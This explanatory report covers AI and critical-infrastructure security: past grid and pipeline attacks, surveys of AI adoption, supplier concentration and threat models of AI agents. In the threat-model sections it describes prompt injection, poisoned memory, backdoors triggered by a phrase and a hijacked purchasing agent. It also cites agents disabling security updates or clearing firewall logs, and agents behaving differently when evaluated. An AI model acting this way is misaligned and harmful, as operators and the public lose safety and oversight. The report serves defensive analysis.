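# AI agents and the security of critical infrastructure: attacks made with AI and attacks on AI

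## Critical infrastructure, AI agents and the meaning of attack surface

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, finance, transport and health care. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. Attackers use agents to break into the computers of the companies and public bodies that run infrastructure. These operators also install their own AI, which attackers can target through its training data, its components and the material it processes. How much damage either kind of attack could do depends on how operators arrange their computers, which they were doing long before AI.

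### Information technology and operational technology

Information technology (IT) consists of an organisation's office computers, servers and networks, which handle data such as email, bills and payroll. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment. Most of it is industrial control systems, which open valves and switch power lines. According to NIST, the US standards institute, all critical infrastructures contain OT. Even a bank uses some to cool its data centre and lock its doors, though nearly all the harm from a bank's failure would come through its IT.

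IT staff worry most about keeping data confidential and correct, but people who look after operational technology (OT) put human safety first and the continuous running of the process second, as Stouffer, Pease and colleagues explain in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Operators often can't restart a control system at short notice, as they could an office server, because stopping it stops production. They have to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the operator need to test a software fix thoroughly before it is installed, and many plants run operating systems whose makers no longer issue fixes.

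The age of OT equipment makes this worse. IT components last three to five years, while OT often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer. Equipment that old may have no encryption, error logs or password protection, and too little memory to add them. Some vendors' contracts also forbid operators from installing third-party security software. A flaw that an office would fix in a week can therefore remain in a plant for a very long time.

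Isolation used to make up for much of this. Early OT ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols, and nothing connected it to the outside. Cheap standard networking has since replaced much of that equipment, because companies wanted remote access and live data at head office. The isolation that remains is mostly segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a break-in at one part does not open the rest. Engineers commonly draw the divisions as a stack called the Purdue model, with sensors and motors at the bottom, then controllers, then the operators' screens and site-wide records, and the business networks on top. The boundary that matters most to an attacker is just below the business networks.

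### From the office to the plant

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack on a control system into two stages. The first looks like espionage against any company. The attackers study the target, get into the office network with a deceptive email or a stolen login, set up a channel for controlling the machines they have reached, and move through the network collecting passwords and documents. Many of the useful documents, such as plans and engineering files for the plant, are already on the office network. This stage ends only when the attackers break into the control system itself, perhaps through a remote-access link or a supplier's connection. Good segmentation puts several layers between the office network and the control system, which gives defenders a chance to notice the intruders at each one. An operator who connects control equipment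 directly to the internet loses that advantage.

Attackers inside the control system still have work to do before they can cause a blackout. In the second stage, they must develop an attack that works on that particular plant and test it on similar equipment before using it. This requires engineering knowledge. Each control system is designed around one process, so attackers who want a chosen, predictable physical effect have to understand that process and the safety systems meant to prevent dangerous states. Assante and Lee therefore rate simple disruption as much easier than manipulating a process in a designed way, which is what breaks equipment or injures people. The preparation may require buying the same hardware, and a long time can pass between the two stages.

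Some control equipment is so delicate that merely searching the network for devices can knock out its communications. An intruder may therefore cause a disruption by accident, and presumably so could an AI agent exploring a network at speed.

Assante and Lee concluded that control networks are easier to defend than office networks. This depends heavily on the network being well designed, which is harder to assume as control networks become less isolated, a trend Stouffer and colleagues describe.

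### Ukraine and Colonial Pipeline

Attacks from before AI agents show both stages. On 23 December 2015, about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors lost power. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, traces the intrusion back more than six months, to emails that office staff opened. The attackers used stolen logins to cross into the control networks, where they had to learn three different control programs, one for each company. On the day of the outage, they took over the operators' workstations and opened the breakers at 27 or more substations. Their malicious software helped them get in and slowed the repairs, but they cut the power themselves, by remote control. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, and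 the analysts rated the effect on the power system as low. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since attributed the campaign to Russian state actors, in an update to its *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

A year later, software did the switching. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report*, attackers probably entered the office network of Ukrenergo, the Ukrainian transmission company, early in 2016. In December they reached the controls of a substation near Kyiv through a machine connected to both the office and control networks. A fifth of the city's residents lost power. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) calls this the first known blackout from malware designed to attack a grid autonomously. The malware was autonomous in the sense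 that it carried out steps its developers had fixed in advance, without using AI.

The outage lasted little more than an hour. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reported that Joe Slowik, a researcher at the security firm Dragos, came to believe the attackers had wanted wider outages and physical damage. Outsiders can seldom establish intent with much confidence. But if Slowik is right, the case shows how hard the second stage is, because the attackers had months of access and purpose-built software and still fell short of their aims.

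The attack on Colonial Pipeline, whose pipes carry nearly half of the fuel consumed on the US East Coast, went differently. In May 2021 a criminal group, DarkSide, attacked the company with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a committee of the House of Representatives in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) that an employee found the ransom note just before five in the morning on 7 May. The ransomware had encrypted IT systems, and by ten past six staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline to keep it from reaching the OT. The company began returning all its lines to service only on the evening of 12 May. By then much of the eastern United States was short of fuel, and the company had paid a ransom of $4.4 million, most of which the Justice Department later recovered, as Tucker and Fox reported in *Colonial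 Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack* (2021). Blount was defending his own company's decisions while the investigation was still open, but the sequence of events does not depend on his judgement of those decisions.

The attackers in Ukraine manipulated a physical process, which was far more difficult than halting a business, as DarkSide did at Colonial. Yet Colonial's customers waited five days for service to resume, while Ukraine's waited a few hours. An AI tool that helps only with breaking into office networks could therefore matter a great deal to infrastructure. A break-in at a power company also doesn't, by itself, show that the intruders could have cut off power.

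### What an AI agent consists of

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by security agencies from five countries, describes the parts of an agent. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work. The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, announced the guidance on 30 April and summarised its five groups of risk, which concern privileges, design, behaviour, structure and accountability (NSA, 2026).

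Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. Developers connect the model to tools, such as a search engine or an email account, and to outside data sources, and add a memory and a planning routine. Permissions determine what the tools can access or change. Someone sets a goal, such as keeping a server's downtime low, and a condition for starting work. The agent then breaks the goal into steps, takes one, reads the result and chooses the next. Some agents start other agents to do parts of the job.

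A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but its output is text for a person, who decides what to do about it. If a chatbot names the wrong valve to close, an engineer can ignore it, whereas an agent with the necessary permissions would close the valve itself.

Plants have long used equipment that acts without a human. A controller that stops a pump at a set pressure may have done so for years with nobody watching. It differs from an agent in that an engineer wrote its rules and can check every one of them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other agencies helped to write or joined, distinguishes such fixed logic from machine learning, where a model's behaviour comes from data. With language models, the same request can also produce different answers, because developers usually build in some randomness.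 An agent built on a language model inherits this variability, chooses its own steps, and takes in open-ended material such as email.

For now, predictive machine learning and language models are mostly used at different levels of the Purdue model. CISA places predictive machine learning at the plant levels, where it detects faults and estimates when a machine will need maintenance. It places language models typically in the business networks, where they sometimes work on data exported from the plant. Agents also appear in the business networks, which is where intruders usually arrive. This division may not last, because vendors have begun to sell control equipment with built-in AI, and some of this equipment needs an internet connection to work.

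### Attack surface, and three ways AI can raise risk

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could enter it, affect it or take data from it. For a water company without AI, these include staff inboxes, remote-access links and visiting contractors' laptops. An agent adds its model, its memory, each of its tools and every source it reads. ASD's ACSC concludes that each component widens the surface, which is plainly right in terms of the number of entry points. But that number doesn't measure how bad a break-in would be. An agent with twenty tools that can only look things up may be safer than one with a single tool that can pay invoices.

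The agencies give the example of a company that lets a purchasing agent into its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that is led to use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Their usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the permissions its task needs.

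AI can raise the risk to infrastructure in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

- **Attackers use AI.** A model may write the deceptive email, or an agentic offensive framework, software that directs AI agents through the stages of a cyberattack, may take on much of the intrusion. An intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico, is one reported case. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, matter here because no company can cut off a user who has a copy. The victim need not own any AI at all.

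- **Attackers target AI.** The best-known method is prompt injection, text that makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly, and can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it: a doctored camera image, for instance.

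- **AI does harm with no attacker.** A model can drift, losing accuracy as the plant changes and its training data goes out of date. It can raise false alarms until operators stop paying attention, or give them an invented answer that sounds right. Staff who lean on it may lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. CISA's advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

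Real cases will not always fit these divisions. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. No attacker is involved, but the missing updates make the system easier to attack. The divisions still matter in practice because even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not address drift, and an operator who bans AI from the premises is still exposed to attackers who use it.

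### The evidence and its weaknesses

Surveys can show where operators use AI and whose products they buy, but their accuracy depends on how well respondents know their own systems. A vendor may have added AI to a device without anyone at the plant noticing. Threat models, which work through the ways an attacker could harm a system, are good for finding possible attacks but provide little information about how often they happen.

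Incident reports describe real events, but usually from partial evidence. The American team that went to Ukraine after the 2015 blackout interviewed staff at six organisations and found that their accounts agreed, yet CISA acknowledges that the team could not independently review the technical evidence. Few attacks are studied as closely as that one. Plants often keep few of the records that investigators need, the victim or a company that sells security may write the report, and intrusions that nobody notices go unreported.

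Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. Researchers can release an agent on a cyber range, a simulated network for safely testing attack and defence, and measure how far it gets. However, a range is simpler than a working utility and may have no defenders or machinery. The agent may also behave differently when it is being evaluated, as ASD's ACSC warns. In experiments on AI systems, researchers poison a model's data or plant hostile instructions for it to read. These experiments show that an attack works under conditions the researchers chose, which often include access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

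Official guidance draws on the judgement of people who see many incidents. But the agencies seldom publish tests of their recommendations, and some of the cases they describe, such as the purchasing agent, are invented.

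## Surveys of where operators use AI and which suppliers they share

A count of companies that use AI is a poor guide to risk unless it separates systems that advise people, such as a demand forecast that an engineer reads, from systems that act, such as a program that sets pump speeds.

Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, grade AI systems on five levels of autonomy and rate the security risk as higher at each level. At the lowest level, a system gives a fixed answer to each request. In the middle, it uses tools in a preset way, and at the highest level it plans, acts and learns continuously. The scale measures how freely a system plans but not what it can access or control, so a useful survey of operators would cover both.

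### Power, water and transport

Electricity companies have used machine learning for years to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Schedulers use the forecasts to decide which power stations should run, and they keep some capacity in reserve because forecasts are never exact. An attacker who skewed a forecast could make power more expensive, but customers would lose power only if the error exhausted the reserve. Other models detect early signs of failure in transformers and turbines, or identify damaged lines in drone photographs, and a crew then goes to check. These models all advise staff, whereas software often decides when large batteries charge and discharge and sends the commands itself.

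Water companies also use models to forecast demand and to find leaks from pressure and flow readings. Some models calculate when to run the pumps to take advantage of cheap electricity, or how much chemical to add during treatment. Depending on how the company has set up the model, an operator may approve each change or the software may send it straight to the controller. If no operator approves the changes, the main protection left is the fixed limits that engineers have built into the controller.

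In transport, railways and airlines use AI models to plan maintenance, and road authorities use them to predict congestion. Adaptive traffic lights change their own timings, though many use conventional rules rather than machine learning. AI directly controls driverless taxis, steering and braking with nobody at the wheel. False sensor readings and altered images are a particular danger to such vehicles.

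Office staff in all three sectors also use chatbots and agents to write code, search documents and deal with email. An intruder who took over one of these tools would still have to get into the operational technology (OT) to disrupt the physical service.

This list of uses does not show how common each one is. Counting them is hard because staff may not know that a device contains AI. Official inventories are also incomplete, because a government department can list the AI that it runs itself, but in many countries private companies and local authorities own most of the power lines, pipes and buses. A questionnaire that asked utilities only whether they used AI would not distinguish a chatbot in the billing office from a program that doses chlorine.

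Financial regulators have asked their own sector more precise questions, which could also be put to utilities and railways. The percentages from the financial surveys can't be applied to those operators, because their equipment and rules are different.

### What financial firms let AI do

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series of surveys by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance. Of the 196 firms that responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the respondents and the scope changed between surveys.

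Only 105 of the firms completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had agents that support human decisions. On a separate question about how far agents could act, 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. A firm could have more than one kind of agent.

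For security, the 46% matters more than the 2% that press reports emphasized, because an agent confined to preset rules can still act, and an attacker who controls it can do whatever the rules permit. That could be very little, such as filing requests for the IT department. The most common agents in the survey help with office work or write code. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned uses.

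Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reported that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. A percentage of firms can therefore be a poor guide to how much AI is in use, because a bank with hundreds of systems counts the same as an insurer with two. About 31% of systems were in operations and IT, and no other business area had more than 11%. Firms rated about 7% of their systems as high materiality, meaning roughly that the business would suffer badly if they went wrong.

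Large trading firms have also been cautious about agents. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* article. Trading programs that follow fixed rules have placed orders without a person for decades, so the restriction is presumably on AI choosing what to buy and sell.

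The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a wider survey supported by the British foreign ministry, found fewer firms with agents. It drew on 628 organisations: 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Among the financial firms, 52% were adopting agents, including 29% that were only running pilots. The most common uses of AI of any kind, again counting pilots, were automating office processes (79%), writing software (75%) and presenting data (75%). Firms also used AI for customer support (74%), fraud detection (57%) and credit-risk modelling (54%).

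In fraud detection, the line between advising and acting can be blurred. Some models only flag a suspicious payment for an investigator, but many banks let the system hold the payment until someone has reviewed it. The Cambridge figure includes both arrangements. An attacker who corrupted a system that can hold payments could let stolen money through or block honest customers' payments.

The gap between 80% and 52% is probably due in large part to differences in who answered and how each questionnaire defined an agent. The Cambridge sample included many small firms, and 53% of its financial respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. The Bank and the FCA describe their results as evidence about the firms that took part. Neither figure can be treated as the share for the whole financial sector. Both surveys also rely on what firms reported about themselves.

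In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank's survey respondents held a similar view. The committee wants safeguards to increase as agents are given more authority.

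### A few suppliers behind many firms

British financial firms get a growing share of their AI systems from outside suppliers. These suppliers provided 39% of the systems in the 2026 survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among high-materiality systems, their share rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

That second increase applies to a smaller share of systems, because firms rated 7% of their systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024. Multiplying the two percentages for each year shows that highly material systems bought from suppliers fell from about 6% of all reported systems to about 4%. Their number still rose, because firms reported more highly material systems and bought a larger share of them. Firms therefore depend more on suppliers for their most important systems, but these are a small minority of the systems they run.

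Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reported that only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. A bank in this position would struggle to detect tampering with a model on its own and would have to wait for the supplier to discover and report it.

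Many of the firms share suppliers. In the 2026 survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers had 79% of the relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT. This share is based on the number of relationships, so a small contract presumably counts as much as a large one. Model supply is less concentrated but has become more so. The top three accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022.

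In the Cambridge survey, 76% of the financial firms that answered used OpenAI's foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Google's were in use at 57% and Anthropic's at 35%. For cloud services, 46% used Amazon, 29% Microsoft and 24% Google. The percentages overlap because a firm can use several suppliers, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that its cloud figures do not reflect market share. The figures also do not show whether a firm with two suppliers keeps one as a spare or needs both every day.

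Customers can't see some of the suppliers they share. In the Cambridge report, a commentary by economists from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, divides AI supply into five layers: chips and other hardware, cloud services, training data, foundation models, and the applications people use. Some of the largest companies operate in most or all of these layers. A bank could buy a fraud detector from one vendor and a customer-service agent from another, and find out during a failure that both run on the same model in the same cloud.

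### What financial authorities make of it

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, produced *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) at the request of the South African presidency of the G20. Its staff surveyed member authorities and received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Generative AI seemed to play little part in critical functions so far, but the board expects that growing use could make some suppliers critical.

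It suggests judging a firm's dependence on a service by four things: whether losing the service would seriously impair the firm, how few suppliers provide it, whether the firm could switch to another, and how many other institutions the same failure would hit. Most authorities that monitor AI suppliers do so by asking firms how many systems they have and who made them. The board found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth whether firms could switch, arguably the most important of the four. Surveys also generally leave out the suppliers, who know best what their customers have in common.

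For a 2024 report, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) questioned people in capital markets, who named dependence on vendors and concentration among vendors as key vulnerabilities. In the 2026 survey of British firms, 40% of respondents also rated critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years. These are informed opinions, but they are a better measure of concern than of actual risk.

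There is less evidence from actual failures. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that outages of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, were associated with trading volumes, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors were using one company's product for its outages to affect the market, though the association could have other explanations. The outages did not cause a crisis.

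The Bank of England's committee is also concerned that if many agents read the same news and respond in the same way, they could move deposits and investments faster than banks or regulators can react. Business Quarter noted that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The FSB says there is little empirical evidence so far that AI has made markets move together. The Bank is studying the question with simulated markets in which agents manage portfolios.

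The British Treasury has responded to the concentration of suppliers by designating four companies as critical third parties, which brings some of their services under the regulators' oversight. The four companies are the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. All four sell cloud services, and two also develop widely used models. The Treasury has not designated OpenAI, the most widely used model supplier in the Cambridge survey.

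### One supplier or a hundred

A simplified calculation shows why sharing a supplier worries the authorities even when the supplier is no more likely to fail than anyone else. Suppose that each of 100 operators has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, and that the fate of one has no bearing on the fate of the others. On average there will be one victim a year. The chance of exactly *k* victims is

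C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*),

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* operators out of 100. Adding this up for every *k* from ten to 100 gives about 0.000000076. In other words, the chance that ten or more operators are hit in the same year is about 1 in 13 million.

Now suppose all 100 operators depend on one supplier with a 1% yearly chance of compromise, and that a compromise there reaches every customer. The average is still one victim a year (1% of 100). But the chance that ten or more operators are hit in a year is now 1%, about 130,000 times higher, and when that happens all 100 are hit.

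A middle case, in which three suppliers each serve a third of the operators, is relevant because the top three cloud companies have so much of the British market. If the suppliers fail independently, the chance that ten or more operators are hit rises to about 3%, because any one of the three failing would be enough. But a single failure does less damage, hitting about 33 operators. All 100 are hit only if all three suppliers fail in the same year, which has a one-in-a-million chance.

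| Arrangement | Average victims per year | Chance of a year with no victims | Chance of ten or more victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate operators | 1 | 37% | about 1 in 13 million |
| Three suppliers, a third of operators each | 1 | 97% | 3% |
| One supplier for all | 1 | 99% | 1% |

The third column shows why past experience can mislead. Separate operators would suffer a break-in somewhere in most years, and people would call the sector insecure. Operators sharing one supplier would have a 90% chance of going a decade without an incident, so the arrangement would look very safe until it failed.

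The model's figure of 1 in 13 million is far too optimistic because real operators are never fully independent. They run much of the same software, and the same criminals attack them. The one-supplier case is too pessimistic because it assumes that a compromise always reaches every customer. A water company that uses the supplier's AI to draft letters would lose very little, and one that can go back to manual operation might lose a day. The model also leaves out the weaknesses operators had before they shared a supplier, which remain in addition to the supplier's own. Attackers also choose their targets, and a supplier with 100 infrastructure customers is worth far more effort than any one of them, which could push its chance of compromise above 1%.

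The shared supplier's chance of compromise could also be well below 1%, and this is the best argument for sharing. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that well-resourced suppliers can improve their customers' cyber and operational resilience. A large cloud company can pay for security specialists around the clock, while a small water utility may have nobody whose main job is security. Suppose the shared supplier's chance of compromise is 0.1%, a tenth of what each operator's would be alone. The average number of victims then falls from one a year to one every ten years. But the chance of ten or more victims in a year is 1 in 1,000, still about 13,000 times higher than for the separate operators.

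The better arrangement depends on whether 100 failures at once are worse than 100 failures spread over many years. A company's own losses may be about the same either way, but the public is usually worse off when the failures happen together. When one bank's payments stop, its customers can often use another bank, and when one utility has an emergency, its neighbours can lend crews and equipment. Neither is possible if they all fail on the same day. The case for sharing suppliers is therefore strongest for office work, where an outage is a nuisance, and weakest for services that have to back each other up.

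Using more suppliers limits the worst outcome, but the board warns that too many make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage. Open-weight models can also reduce this dependence, because an operator with its own copy can keep using the model when the supplier's service is down. But if the model itself is corrupt, every operator that downloaded it has the same flaw.

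## Threat models of an AI agent, part by part

A threat model of an AI agent sets out the agent's parts, who could influence each one and when, and what harm could follow. Suppose a water company has an agent that plans maintenance. It reads fault reports, manuals and suppliers' emails, keeps notes on past repairs, orders spare parts and books repair crews. People could interfere with it at three stages: training, when a developer builds the model; deployment, when the company connects the agent to its tools and sets its permissions; and use, when the agent does its daily work.

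### The parts and who can reach them

The water company almost certainly bought its model rather than training one. Developers train large language models on text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page might get poisoned material into the training data. Someone who can alter the model itself, such as an employee of the developer or a person who offers a doctored open-weight model for download, can plant a backdoor more reliably. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, cites research in which backdoors survived further training by the model's users. If the company's model had a backdoor, its agent might work correctly for months and order the wrong part only when a certain phrase appeared in a fault report.

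The agent's standing instructions describe its job and its limits. Staff at the developer or the water company write them during deployment, and careless wording can cause harm even without an attacker. For example, an agent told only to minimise repair costs might put off necessary repairs. During use, anyone who can type a request can try to override the instructions. A language model receives instructions and data together as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts it should obey. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to a flaw that has let attackers slip commands into databases for decades.

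If an agent reads outside data, people with no account at the company can attack it. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's email account could send the agent a message containing hostile instructions. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, might make the agent order unneeded parts, forward confidential plans or spend time on pointless tasks. The victim is often the agent's legitimate user, who may never have seen the instructions. Experiments are needed to measure how often such attacks succeed.

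Memory prolongs the effect of a single bad message. If an agent saves a false note that a certain pump needs no inspection, it may act on the note weeks later. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) reviewed 98 papers, advisories and other reports and found 34 distinct attacks on agents' memories and reference documents. In 31 of them, the planted material took effect only when the agent retrieved it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) observes that companies increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model. Risks that used to arise in a controlled training process therefore now arise in everyday use.

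The maker of each tool has some influence over the agent that uses it, and so does anyone who breaks into the maker's systems. An agent chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions, and ASD's ACSC warns that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions. A tool's replies also go back to the model as text, so a malicious tool can include instructions in them. Testing a tool at deployment isn't enough, because its maker can change it later. The possible damage depends on what the agent's tools can do. A hijacked maintenance agent could fail to send a crew to a broken pump, but it could not open a valve unless someone had given it a tool for that.

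An agent logs in to other systems with credentials, which administrators issue at deployment. A thief who copies a credential can use it without access to the agent, and monitoring software may not react because the activity comes from a familiar account. Credentials can also spread without theft. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a programming agent hands a task to a less privileged agent and passes its own powerful credential along with it. An outsider who can send requests to the less privileged agent can then make it delete a company's code.

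Links between agents expose them to impostors and altered messages, and also spread mistakes. Sotiropoulos describes a security agent that misreads ordinary network traffic as an attack. Other agents trust the alert and start isolating machines and shutting down services, which causes an outage. At a water company, that could cut engineers off from remote pumping stations. An attacker could cause the same outage by planting a false alert.

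### The agencies' five groups of risk

In their joint guidance, ASD's ACSC and five other agencies sort these dangers into five groups, each with an invented example. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, like a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. Design and configuration risks come from how a company sets up an agent. In the agencies' example, a company adds another firm's scheduling component to its customer-support agent and gives the component broad access without a proper review. An attacker who compromises the component can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company has not separated them.

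Behaviour risks come from what the agent does, either because its goal was badly specified or because an attacker manipulated it. For example, an insider asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and also clear the firewall's logs, and it does both.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. In the agencies' hypothetical example, a small flaw in how several agents divide up their work leads them to replan repeatedly until they strain the system. The agents also accept each other's invented outputs as true, and one picks a malicious tool, so no single fault explains the result. Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused a failure, for instance which agent or design decision caused a wrong payment that passed through several agents.

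These groups mix causes with consequences, and they overlap. The agencies list the update agent under behaviour, but it was also a privilege problem, because it could do the damage only because it had write access across the file system and took orders from someone outside the IT team. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, where a company might consider the same problem twice, but it would cause trouble for anyone who used the groups to count incidents.

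### The purchasing agent as a confused deputy

In the agencies' example, an attacker exploits a purchasing agent through a minor tool. The example shows that a lot can depend on one permission, some misplaced trust and a missing check.

Of the agent's permissions, the power to approve payments mattered most. With access only to email and contracts, the attacker could have stolen information or altered terms, but somebody else would still have had to release the money. The power to change contracts added to the danger because the attacker could make a false payment look legitimate by altering the contract to match. The company could have limited the agent to approving small payments to known suppliers, but removing its power over payments entirely would have defeated much of the purpose of using an agent to manage purchasing.

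The attacker got in because the purchasing agent trusted the tool. Other agents had come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs, so they had no reason to check its approvals.

The company checked the agent's permissions only when it deployed the agent. Checking them again at every payment would not alone have stopped the attacker, because the agent did have permission to approve payments. The company also needed to check who the agent was acting for and whether that person could have approved the payment directly. Because it did not, the case is an example of a confused deputy and not just of excessive access. The logs looked normal for the same reason. They correctly recorded that the agent approved the payments but did not show who it was acting for.

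Such a check fails if the attacker has also stolen a manager's login. It is hard to apply when an agent has read text from many people, because software can't easily tell whose words led to the decision.

### Where the taxonomies disagree

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, they list four goals: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information and getting round restrictions on its use. The capabilities are control of the training data, the model or the material the model will read, and the ability to send the model requests. This makes their scheme unusually clear about what an attacker needs. Indirect prompt injection, for example, requires control of a document or web page but no direct access to the agent. They give agents only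 a short section, because research on agent security was still early in March 2025. The scheme does not cover a company's own mistakes in setting permissions, which is where the purchasing agent's trouble began.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, lists ten risks for AI agents: goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), announcing the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, insisted that the risks were "not theoretical", but named an actual incident or demonstrated exploit for only six, and none for privilege abuse, insecure messages, cascading failures or misplaced trust. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework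 Report* (2025) criticises OWASP's lists for their deliberately narrow scope and thin coverage of an AI system's life cycle, though Cisco was presenting its own framework.

Truong-Le and colleagues collected 284 attacks and assigned each to one of eight classes by the mechanism that made it work. They recorded separately where the attacker inserts something and what later triggers it. In 33 attacks, for example, the attacker tampers with a tool's description, and the attack takes effect when the agent selects or uses the tool.

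Only the agencies classified the purchasing agent themselves. The other placements in the table follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Includes harm with no attacker | Place of the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC | Source of the risk, or its aftermath | Yes | Privilege |
| Vassilev and colleagues | System, stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | No | Corrupted output, through control of material the agent reads |
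| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Most prominent risks | Yes | Identity and privilege abuse, with tool misuse and supply chain |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Mechanism of the attack | No | Tools or supply chain, depending on how the attacker compromised the tool |

The most important disagreement for an operator is whether a risk must involve an attacker. The agencies classify an agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts as a behaviour risk. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves out failures that involve no adversary, and Truong-Le and colleagues leave out ordinary model errors. A utility that relied on the NIST taxonomy alone would overlook failures caused by bad instructions to its own agent.

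Sources also use the term "rogue agent" differently. To ASD's ACSC, it means a compromised agent that spreads problems to other agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also use it for an agent that starts to misbehave on its own. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue that applies OWASP's list to documented incidents, extends the term to agents that attackers operate. Counts of rogue agents from different sources may therefore not be comparable.

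Most incidents also fit several categories. Of the registry's 451 incidents, 350 had more than one OWASP label, and the average was 2.14. Truong-Le and colleagues allowed only one class per attack, but choosing it still took judgement. Two people classified the attacks independently and agreed on 79% of the 159 that could be compared. They disagreed, for example, about a backdoor that became active when an agent used a tool, which one coder called a tool attack and the other a backdoor. It was finally classed as a backdoor because the tool use only triggered the attack. The coders agreed much less on what counted as a separate attack. Before they reconciled their lists, only 164 of 367 entries appeared in both.

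Threats can rank differently depending on whether we count attacks or sources. Tool attacks were the largest class in the review, accounting for 70 of the 284 attacks, compared with 57 for prompt injection. But 38 of the 98 sources covered prompt injection, while only 21 covered tool attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that these numbers reflect what researchers have written about, not what happens to real companies.

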